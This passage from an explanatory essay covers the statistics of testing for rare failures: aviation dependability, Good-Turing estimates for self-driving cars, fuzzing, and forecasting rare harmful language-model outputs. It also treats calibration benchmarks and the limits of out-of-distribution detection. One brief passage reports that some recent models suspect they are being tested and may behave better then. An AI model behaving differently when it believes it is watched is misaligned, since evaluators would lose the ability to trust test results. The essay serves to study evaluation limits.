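Aviation regulators commonly require that critical equipment in an airliner fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that rate through testing takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

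Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a stricter target in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

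Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean record implies about the future. They show that someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, should expect another $t$ clean hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is only 10%. An engineer may have good reasons to be more confident, such as a long history of similar systems that worked. But an engineer who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million must have believed nearly the same thing before the tests began, so the tests would have contributed almost nothing to that belief.

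Repairing faults during testing helps less as the remaining faults become rarer, as in the earlier example of a weekly fault and a ten-yearly one. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which engineers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they calculated, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

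Faster computers have since weakened part of this argument. If 10,000 computers each simulate a flight at 1,000 times real speed, they complete 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this progress but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulated surroundings are right and whether the program that judges the results can be trusted. As with unforeseen changes in the setting, a small doubt can use up the whole allowed failure rate, such as a one-in-1,000 chance that the simulator omits a condition that would make the real system fail once in a million hours.

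### A billion miles and two kinds of world

The failure rate after testing depends on how many different faults cause the failures, which the total number of failures doesn't reveal. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its developers drive a billion test miles, see about 1,000 surprises, and fix every kind they find. How much this lowers the failure rate depends on whether there are few kinds of surprise or many.

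In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. The developers will meet each kind about ten times. The chance of missing any particular kind is $e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000, so they will almost certainly find all 100 and, if their repairs work, eliminate them.

In the other world, there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 billion miles. Any particular kind has about a 1% chance of occurring during the billion-mile test, so the developers find and fix about 1,000 kinds and leave about 99,000. The car then meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million, an improvement of about 1%.

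Real roads are probably somewhere in between, with some common kinds of surprise and a long tail of rare ones. If so, testing helps a great deal until developers have dealt with the common ones, and very little afterwards. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argues that such a tail could make acceptable safety unreachable for developers who only drive, wait for failures and fix them. Whether the real tail is that heavy is an empirical question, and his 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

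### How a tester could tell the two worlds apart

The developers have seen about 1,000 surprises in either world, but the surprises repeat in one and hardly ever do in the other. The Good–Turing estimate described earlier quantifies this difference. Here, it is the number of kinds of surprise seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven.

To see why it works, take a kind of surprise that occurs with a small probability $p$ in each mile. The chance that it occurs exactly once in $n$ miles is about $np\,e^{-np}$. Dividing by $n$ gives

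$$p \times e^{-np}$$

This is the rate at which a kind of surprise occurs, multiplied by the chance that it didn't occur during the test. Adding this up over every kind gives the expected rate at which the car will meet kinds that the test missed. So the number of kinds that turned up only once shows how many others the test narrowly missed.

| After a billion test miles | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
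|---|---|---|
| Surprises met | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once, on average | 0.05 | 990 |
| Average Good–Turing estimate, per mile | 4.5 in 100 billion | about 1 in a million |

In the world with 100 kinds, most testers would see no kind exactly once, so their estimate would be zero. The figure of 4.5 in 100 billion is the average estimate over many such tests. In the world with 100,000 kinds, a tester would see about 990 kinds exactly once, give or take about 30, and would know that the repairs had barely helped.

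The tester could also estimate how many kinds remain unseen. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species in a forest. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these methods to machine learning, cites a lower bound that Anne Chao published in 1984. In its simplest form, the bound is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 would turn up once and about five twice, so the bound would be $990^2/(2 \times 5)$, or about 98,000, close to the true 99,000 unseen kinds. A count as small as five varies a lot by luck, so any one tester's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

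Testers can calculate the Good–Turing estimate without listing possible surprises, but they have to decide which surprises are of the same kind. A flooded underpass and a flooded ford should count as one kind if the same repair handles both, and otherwise as two. If testers treat every scene as unique, every kind occurs exactly once and the estimate is 100%. If they group all floods together when the repair works for only half, the estimate will be too low.

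The estimate's mathematical guarantee is also weak for very rare events. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the estimate to study errors about facts that appear only once in training data, states a margin of error that is wide because it has to hold for every possible distribution. For a billion independent samples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.6 in 10,000, or 160 times the rate in Koopman's example. The estimate is far more accurate than that in Koopman's two worlds, but the general guarantee alone is too loose to distinguish them.

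*Blind-Spot Mass* adapts the method to situations that appeared in the data too rarely for a system to handle them reliably. A developer might require at least 20 examples of each situation and estimate what share of future cases will involve situations with fewer. This is closer to what developers need to know, since a system can rarely learn enough from one photograph of a flooded road.

### Why a list of novelties is never complete

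Developers can write scenarios and stage them on a closed track or generate them in a simulator, rather than wait for surprises on the road. Koopman raises the same objection to both methods in his slides: "Only tests things you have thought of!"

Boult and colleagues argue on logical grounds that any method of constructing novelties is limited to a closed world. The method starts from defined worlds and states and a list of ways to transform them, and these definitions determine everything it can produce. A simulator with 50 vehicles, 30 kinds of weather and 200 pedestrian behaviours can produce an enormous number of scenes, but none in which a cyclist carries a mirror, unless one of those ingredients already covers it. Boult and colleagues therefore define novelty by a test of whether a given input is new, rather than by a method for making new inputs.

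The argument is correct, but it follows from the definition of a closed world, so it can't show how much the omissions matter. The situations outside a simulator's range may be too rare to matter, or the car may handle them anyway. It's also possible to build a generator that leaves nothing out. A program that sets every pixel at random could in principle produce any picture a camera can take, including the cyclist with the mirror. But practically all of its output would be noise, and nobody could say what a car should do in response. In practice, then, not knowing which scenes to give more weight is a bigger problem than a generator being unable to produce a dangerous scene.

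ISO 21448, a car industry safety standard built around lists of scenarios, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design has gaps. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on generating scenarios for the standard, ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. Developers are supposed to shrink the unknown and hazardous group until the risk that remains after every planned safeguard is in place is small enough.

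Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the standard assumes developers can write complete enough specifications before release. They describe several incidents that would have been hard to list in advance. A robotaxi following a bus with a pivot in the middle tracked only the front half and drove into the back half. Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. A group of robotaxis stopped in the street, reportedly because a concert elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile phone network.

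As with the missing laboratory tests in Pennsylvania, a careful engineer could have foreseen any one of these, but could hardly have foreseen all of them and the thousands of others that were equally plausible beforehand. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if the tail of rare hazards is heavy enough, finding enough of the unknown ones may cost more than anyone can afford, even after every known hazard has been dealt with.

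### Sampling without a list

Sampling from real use avoids the closed-world problem because the sample can include situations, like the concert, that no tester imagined. The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both use such samples, and neither requires the tester to know what is missing from them.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the idea to conventional software. Security researchers often look for weaknesses with a fuzzer, a program that runs another program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme treats each distinct behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species, and uses the Good–Turing estimate for the chance that the next input will reveal a new one. If no input has caused an error so far, an input that causes one would reveal a new species. The chance of an error on the next input is therefore no greater than the chance of a new species, as *Assurances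 in Software Testing* (2018) also notes. A researcher whose fuzzer has found no errors can therefore still report an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input will cause one.

Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found them reasonably accurate. They held up even though the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results, which violates the theory's assumption of independent draws.

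But the bound applies to inputs from the fuzzer. If users or attackers send a different mix, a one-in-100-million chance per generated input is a poor guide to what will happen with their inputs. Driving on real roads avoids this problem only for the roads and seasons in the sample, and only if future conditions resemble them. It is also more dangerous than simulation, because a real car has to encounter an unlisted hazard before the tester learns of it.

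### Searching for failures

Automated search concentrates on situations where the system might fail, while most random tests cover situations that it handles easily. Koopman describes a robot-testing tool that mixes abnormal values into ordinary messages between components, while a separate monitor checks whether the robot breaks a safety rule. In one case, an infinite value for a joint angle made a robot's arm spin dangerously.

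This partly answers the closed-world argument. The testers had listed "infinity" as a value to try, but they didn't need to know that it would make the arm spin. A search is limited to the world its designers defined, but it can find failures there that they didn't expect. A world built from many ingredients also contains a great many combinations that no person would try.

Tests chosen to expose failures will produce far more of them than a driver would meet, so the tester can't use the share of failed tests as a failure rate. DNV, a company that certifies the safety of ships and industrial equipment, explains a 2026 method for correcting this in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. The method first builds a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts where the system is likely to fail, choosing each new test near the suspected boundary between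 safe and unsafe conditions. It then draws some tests from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation, and weights each result to reflect how often the situation occurs in real use.

Suppose that in one driving scene in 100,000, another car brakes hard at a very short distance, and that the system crashes in half of these scenes. Ten thousand random tests would probably include none of them. If a tester instead uses 5,000 of the 10,000 tests for such scenes, about 2,500 will end in crashes. These scenes make up half the tests but only 1/100,000 of driving, so each counts as 1/50,000 of a test. The estimated crash rate is then 2,500/50,000 divided by 10,000, or five in a million, which is the true rate.

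The tester now knows the failure rate inside the dangerous region much more precisely than random testing could have allowed. Outside it, the rule of three still applies. If the other 5,000 tests came from normal driving and the system passed them all, the upper bound on the failure rate elsewhere is 3/5,000, or 600 in a million, which is 120 times the rate that the search established. The tester can lower this bound only by running more ordinary tests or by assuming that the search found every region where the system fails.

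DNV reports tighter bounds than random testing gave in simulations of a car's cruise control and a small drone. It states that the bounds hold only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed mix of operating conditions is right. If hard braking at short distances is ten times as common in a new city as assumed, the true rate of crashes from such braking is ten times the estimate.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

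A language model may answer billions of requests a day, while its developers test it on thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures in use from these smaller tests by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so in 10,000 runs, a prompt that asks how to make chlorine gas might get 9,999 refusals and instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of getting the instructions, here one in 10,000, the prompt's elicitation probability. A developer who ran each prompt once would see only refusals, but the elicitation probabilities show which prompts are closest to getting a harmful answer.

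The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. If $p$ is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts, then $-\log(-\log p)$ should rise roughly linearly with $\log n$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to larger values of $n$.

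Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces a harmful answer once in a million (10^6) tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent shrank by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer can predict this serious weakness among 100,000 prompts after testing only 1,000, even if none of those tested produced a harmful answer on its first run.

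Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models from 2024, with prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken much more computation.

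This improves on counting failures, since after 900 refusals the rule of three could show only that fewer than about one prompt in 300 works. But it assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, and the researchers checked this over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. It also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast by multiplying together the chances that each future prompt will stay below a danger threshold, which requires the prompts to be independent as well. If thousands of people copy a new trick for getting past a model's refusals from the same post, their prompts can quickly break the assumptions of both independence and an unchanged distribution.

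The developer also has to name the behaviour before measuring how often it occurs. Jones and colleagues could forecast how often a model would give instructions for making chlorine gas because they knew to look for them. Their method can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Searching for prompts that trigger the behaviour doesn't remove this limit. They also note that such a search can miss a weakness by looking in the wrong place, or find one too rare ever to occur in use.

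### When the tested system is not the one in use

All of this evidence is about the version the developers tested. Suppose a car has driven 100 million miles without a certain kind of crash, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such crashes at three per 100 million miles. The company then installs an update with a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes such a crash every 10,000 miles. The expected rate from that possible fault alone is one per million miles, more than 30 times the old bound.

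Littlewood and Strigini say that the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They also cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make things worse as better. Machine learning probably makes this problem harder. An engineer who edits a conventional program can often trace which other parts depend on the change, but retraining can alter numbers throughout a neural network. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to the training data, the model or its surroundings can have very large effects on behaviour.

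The record from before an update is still some evidence of how the system will perform afterward if past updates have usually gone well. The formula Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods also applies to updates. Someone who starts with no opinion and sees $n$ successes in a row should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 30 good updates, that is 31/32, or about 97%. A 3% chance of a serious new fault may be acceptable for a photo album, but it is far too high for a system that has to meet aviation standards.

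Preset scenarios are most useful for retesting a system after an update. A company can't drive another 100 million miles after every update, but it can rerun 100,000 simulated scenarios overnight, including every failure it has recorded. This protects well against old faults coming back but less well against new ones, especially if engineers have adjusted each version until it passed the same scenarios.

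Test results are also useful only if a system behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in real use, which is becoming doubtful for some language models. The output of some recent models often includes suspicions that they are being tested. If such a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, it will look safer in tests than it is.

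## Whether a system can recognise what it has not learned

Nobody can test for every new situation, but a system might cope if it could recognise each one when it arose. A robotaxi that recognised an unfamiliar road layout could stop and ask a person for help, which would cause a delay instead of a crash. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says such systems "know what they don't know", and that building them is harder than it may appear.

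Engineers mostly try to make a system recognise what it has not learned by using its confidence in its answers, or by adding a detector that compares each input with the training data.

### Where confidence figures come from

A classifier calculates a score $z_k$ for each class it can choose. The softmax formula turns these scores into numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

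If a photograph scores 3 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the program is 95% confident that it shows a dog. The formula that converts scores into confidence has no option for "neither". A photograph of a fox also gets a score for each class, and if the fox's muzzle leads to the same two scores, the program will again be 95% confident that it shows a dog.

Developers can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading the probabilities of the words in its answer, by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answer recurs, or by asking the model to state a number. Outsiders often have to rely on the stated number because many companies don't release the word probabilities. This may not matter much, since Yang and colleagues cite a study of models trained on human feedback whose stated numbers could be more reliable than their word probabilities.

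### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers usually group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\right|$$

For example, a program gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, or 80%, a gap of 10 points. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%, so there is no gap. Its calibration error is the average gap across all 100 answers, which is 0.6 times 10 points, or 6 points.

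A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores will help anyone find its wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can achieve zero calibration error by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. In the earlier example, half the students had a 95% chance of finishing on time and half had a 65% chance. A program that gave every student an 80% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use it to tell which students were less likely to finish on time.

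The Brier score does reflect this difference. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. Stating 80% for every student gives a score of 0.16, while stating 95% for one half and 65% for the other gives about 0.14.

### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Some of the answers were facts that no model was likely to have learned, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, models tended to state 25%, the chance of a lucky guess among four options. This suggests that models can recognise some gaps in what they have learned. They were even too modest, because they guessed right far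 more often than that.

The two best models had Brier scores of 0.103 over the whole test, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

Those models date from 2025 and early 2026. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer ones on financial questions whose answers lay in a folder of documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all 123 of its answers came with at least 90% confidence, so its confidence could do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on its most confident answers, but about five percentage points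 overconfident on them when the folder also held irrelevant documents. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times. The grading program also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the models were probably less overconfident than these figures suggest.

Calibration can also vary a lot within a single test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 12 to 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the worst group of answers, however, the error was 50 points for GPT-5.2 and 75 for Gemini 3.1. For GPT-5.2's most confident answers, the error was less than one point, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol later did badly on its most confident answers in Sánchez's different task. If a model's confidence is reliable on one kind of question, a user can't safely assume it will be reliable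 on another.

Models have improved quickly at answering factual questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a difficult factual test, the leading models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 now has the highest accuracy, 79%, and two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The hallucination rate is how often a model makes up an answer instead of declining, out of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. A model that knows little can therefore have a low rate if it often declines to answer. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model.

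### Corrections fitted to old data

Developers can adjust a classifier's confidence after training. In temperature scaling, they divide every score by a number $T$ before applying the softmax formula, and choose the $T$ that best matches confidence to accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. With $T = 2$, the dog photograph's scores of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 95% to 82%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change.

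A value of $T$ chosen on old data may not work on new data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes satellite image classifiers whose $T$ was chosen on clear images. On cloudy images, one classifier had a calibration error of 40.0 points before the correction and 40.3 after. The clear images had provided no information about how clouds would affect it. Another method roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images.

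Corrections can also make calibration worse. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that they helped on ordinary and slightly distorted images, but that temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 and 3.4 points at the two most severe levels of distortion. A plausible explanation is that raising confidence on ordinary images, where it was too low, also raises it on badly distorted ones, where it was already too high. According to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), researchers were slow to study such problems because they long tested most calibration methods only on data similar to the data used to fit them.

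Some shifts can be corrected exactly. Suppose 5% of a clinic's coughing patients have influenza in summer and 35% do in January. In January, a program trained on the summer patients gives one patient a 20% chance of influenza, or odds of 1 to 4. The overall odds have risen about tenfold, from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 1.9, so this patient's odds should rise by the same factor, to a probability of about 72%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this adjustment for label shift. To use it, the clinic must know how common influenza has become and that nothing else has changed.

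The guide also cites evidence that 50 labelled examples from the new setting can recover most of the lost calibration. A clinic could collect 50 influenza tests in days, but the cancer clinic in Pennsylvania had to wait 180 days for each label.

For covariate shift, developers can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same and that the old data covers the new. If the old data contains only photographs of cats and dogs, reweighting it cannot supply examples of foxes.

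Changing how a model is trained may help more than correcting it afterwards. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a training method with a calibration error of 2.4 points on a benchmark of tissue images from different hospitals. This is an impressive result for a real shift, but researchers already knew to test for that shift.

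### Asking several models

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. Engineers might train five networks on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point, and average their answers. The networks usually agree when the training data determines the answer, but may disagree when it doesn't, so disagreement is a warning that they may not have learned the answer.

Ensembles did well in a 2019 comparison by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the comparison also showed that calibration gets worse under distribution shift, even where accuracy partly holds up.

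But five networks that have learned only to separate cats from dogs may all rely on the muzzle and so call the fox a dog. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that disagreement shows how much the training data leaves open about the known labels, not whether an input is new. With more photographs of cats and dogs, the networks would come to agree, and their disagreement would become less useful for detecting foxes. In a small experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that a method that represents many possible versions of a model at once became worse at detecting new inputs as the training data grew.

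Sánchez found that six models from different companies tended to miss the same questions. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.43, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they succeed and fail together. After provisional regrading, it was 0.21. This is a reason not to treat agreement among six models as six independent confirmations, although it wasn't a test of unfamiliar inputs.

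### Setting off an alarm

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how familiar it seems. The simplest score is the classifier's highest softmax confidence. Another measures the distance between the input's features (the numbers the network calculates just before its final answer) and those of the training examples.

Engineers then choose a threshold score, often one that 95% of familiar test inputs pass. The detector flags every input that scores below it, so the other 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms. The detector misses any novel input that scores above the threshold. A higher threshold catches more novel inputs but causes more false alarms.

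Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, confidence scores missed over 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Detection based on distances between features can fail too. In a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, this method rated a familiar image as more familiar than a photograph of a dog only 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

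The National Academies committee explains that a classifier can fail to recognise a novel object as unfamiliar because it learns only the features it needs to tell its classes apart. If the object differs from those classes in some way that never varied in the training data, the network may represent it as if it were familiar. Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features and so detect more unfamiliar objects. But Li and colleagues estimate that even with the largest model they tested, the best possible detector using its features would rate an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one over 5% of the time on a difficult set of images.

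### What no detector can learn

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether a better method could always learn to separate familiar inputs from novel ones after training only on familiar ones. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the method's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with the rules it can choose from. This must hold for every kind of novelty under consideration.

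Under mild conditions, detecting novel inputs is provably unlearnable when they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a detector has trained on photographs of dogs, and the novel inputs are wolves. Some photographs could show either a husky or a wolf. The best rule rejects those photographs if wolves are common and accepts them if wolves are rare. The training set contains only dogs in both cases, so even a very large one can't show which rule is best.

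Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. This can happen when infinitely many inputs are possible and the method can only choose among rules of limited complexity, as with a neural network of fixed size. If there is no overlap and only finitely many inputs are possible, a large enough network can learn detection. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but this is little help in practice. A method could satisfy the theorem by memorising every familiar image and rejecting all others, which would take far more photographs than anyone could collect.

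For cases where the inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible distributions of familiar data, Fang and colleagues also found a condition that determines whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. For each distribution, a single rule must be nearly the best possible both at accepting familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar input that might occur. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

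Garov and Chaudhuri are more hopeful in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They distinguish uniform learnability, where engineers can say in advance how many examples will be enough for any distribution, from non-uniform learnability, where the method will eventually have enough examples, but the number it needs depends on the distribution.

Even non-uniform learning can be impossible if engineers know only that familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel, every method has an expected error of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in some setting. With 10% novel inputs, this minimum is 9%. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an error of 10%, so in the worst case learning hardly helps. The proof also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the available rules are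 simple enough and one of them is perfect.

Detection becomes possible if novel inputs always differ from familiar ones by a known minimum amount. Suppose a factory machine recognises parts by their length, and every foreign part differs by more than 2 mm from any length a familiar part can have. If the detector accepts every part within 2 mm of a training example and rejects the rest, it will never accept a foreign part. It will also mistakenly reject fewer familiar parts as the training examples cover more of the familiar lengths.

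If all familiar parts are also less than 100 mm long, engineers can calculate how much data is enough by dividing the range into 50 intervals of 2 mm each. A familiar part can set off a false alarm only if no training example fell into its interval. After 1,000 examples, the average chance of this is under 2%. This bound holds for any distribution of lengths, a property called uniform learnability. But an input with 100 such measurements would have $50^{100}$, or about $10^{170}$, combinations of intervals, so the same calculation is useless for photographs, which contain even more measurements.

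Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can also work when novel inputs are closer to familiar ones, if the probability of novel inputs is spread smoothly enough that few of them can fall very near familiar ones. They suggest that practical detectors may do better than the worst case because real data often has convenient properties like this. Still, the factory's guarantee depends on the 2 mm gap, and engineers would have to know that foreign parts differ by that much before seeing any.

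### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that the common methods do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Confidence scores measure whether a classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and distance scores measure whether an input's features look unusual. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so classifiers are unsure how to label them even though the images are familiar. Confidence scores barely separated these photographs from unfamiliar images. Classifiers were also as confident about some pictures of striped textures, which are not an ImageNet category, as about familiar photographs.

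To prevent errors, a company needs to know whether an answer is wrong, not just whether the input is unfamiliar. An unfamiliar input may not cause an error, as when the CartPole program kept its pole balanced under altered gravity. Li and colleagues point out that users often want a system to handle noisy images or scans from a new hospital correctly, not just to flag them. Training a network to be unsure about unusual images can make this harder. In one experiment, it cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.

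Familiar inputs can cause errors too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples from traffic-sign recognition. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside that domain but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn. The network may also fail to learn another sign because of how developers set up the training. A detector that compares inputs with the training data might catch the Chinese sign, but it has no basis for flagging a sign that is well represented in that data, even if the network has failed to learn it.

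Low confidence may therefore be a better warning of errors than its record as a novelty detector suggests. Flagging a familiar photograph that contains two objects counts as a false alarm for novelty, but the classifier may well choose the wrong label for it. Checking for low confidence would still miss the fox, which is unfamiliar and misclassified with high confidence.

### New combinations of familiar parts

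Koopman's construction worker with a hand-held stop sign is a difficult case for all these methods. Every part of the scene is familiar, so a detector that checks objects separately has nothing to flag. High confidence is also justified, because the object is a stop sign. The car would make the mistake of stopping briefly and driving on, as it would at a sign fixed in the ground. Koopman also asks what a car would do about a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

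A detector that flagged every new combination of features in a scene would flag many harmless scenes, such as a cyclist passing a bakery van beside a puddle. A million training scenes would cover at most about one in a thousand of the combinations that just 30 features can form. To ignore the harmless ones, the detector would have to distinguish combinations that change what the car should do from those that don't, and a car that could do this reliably would have little need for the detector.

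Koopman says that a robotaxi has to recognise when to ask for help, and that this is far from solved because machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases.

### Fifty thousand alarms

Even an accurate detector has trouble when novelty is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs are novel, and that a detector catches 95% of novel inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
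|---|---|---|
| 100 novel inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 familiar inputs | 49,995 | 949,905 |

The detector misses only five novel inputs, but it raises about 50,000 alarms, of which about 0.2% are real. If a robotaxi stopped at each alarm, it would make more than 500 needless stops for every useful one. If a person checked each alarm, the result would depend on how well people cope with that workload. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 with the detector still catching the same share of novel inputs.

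The example also assumes a lower miss rate than the average that Li and colleagues measured for confidence scores. At that average, the detector would miss more than 60 of the 100 novel inputs and still raise about 50,000 alarms.

The same detector is much more useful when many inputs are novel at once. If 100,000 of the million inputs were novel, the detector would raise about 140,000 alarms, and 68% of them would be for novel inputs. An engineer would notice the change from the total alone, because a million familiar inputs produce about 50,000 alarms, give or take a few hundred. With only 100 novel inputs, the total would rise by about 90, which is too few to notice.

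### Changes that engineers can name, and others

Detection works best for changes that engineers anticipate. They can collect foggy photographs, measure how many a detector misses, and add another sensor if it misses too many. They can also add an "anything else" class to the classifier, although this works only for things that resemble the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then put bottles and cans into the extra class, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which were more like porcupines and keyboards.

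Engineers can't measure how many cases a detector will miss when the change is one that nobody has thought of. A 95% catch rate comes from tests on novelties that somebody has collected, and the rate on others could be 99% or zero. Tuning a detector for one kind of novelty can also make it worse at detecting others. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best revealed one set of unfamiliar images, detection improved for that set and got worse for others.

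People may still notice a change they did not foresee if it affects many inputs and alters something they already count. At the Pennsylvania clinic, telemedicine went from almost no visits to about a quarter of them. Staff could have noticed this without having imagined the pandemic, but they would still have had to find out whether it made the predictions worse. A single construction worker with a hand-held sign would not show up in any such count, and the car has only a few seconds to respond.

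## What prediction sets and abstention can guarantee

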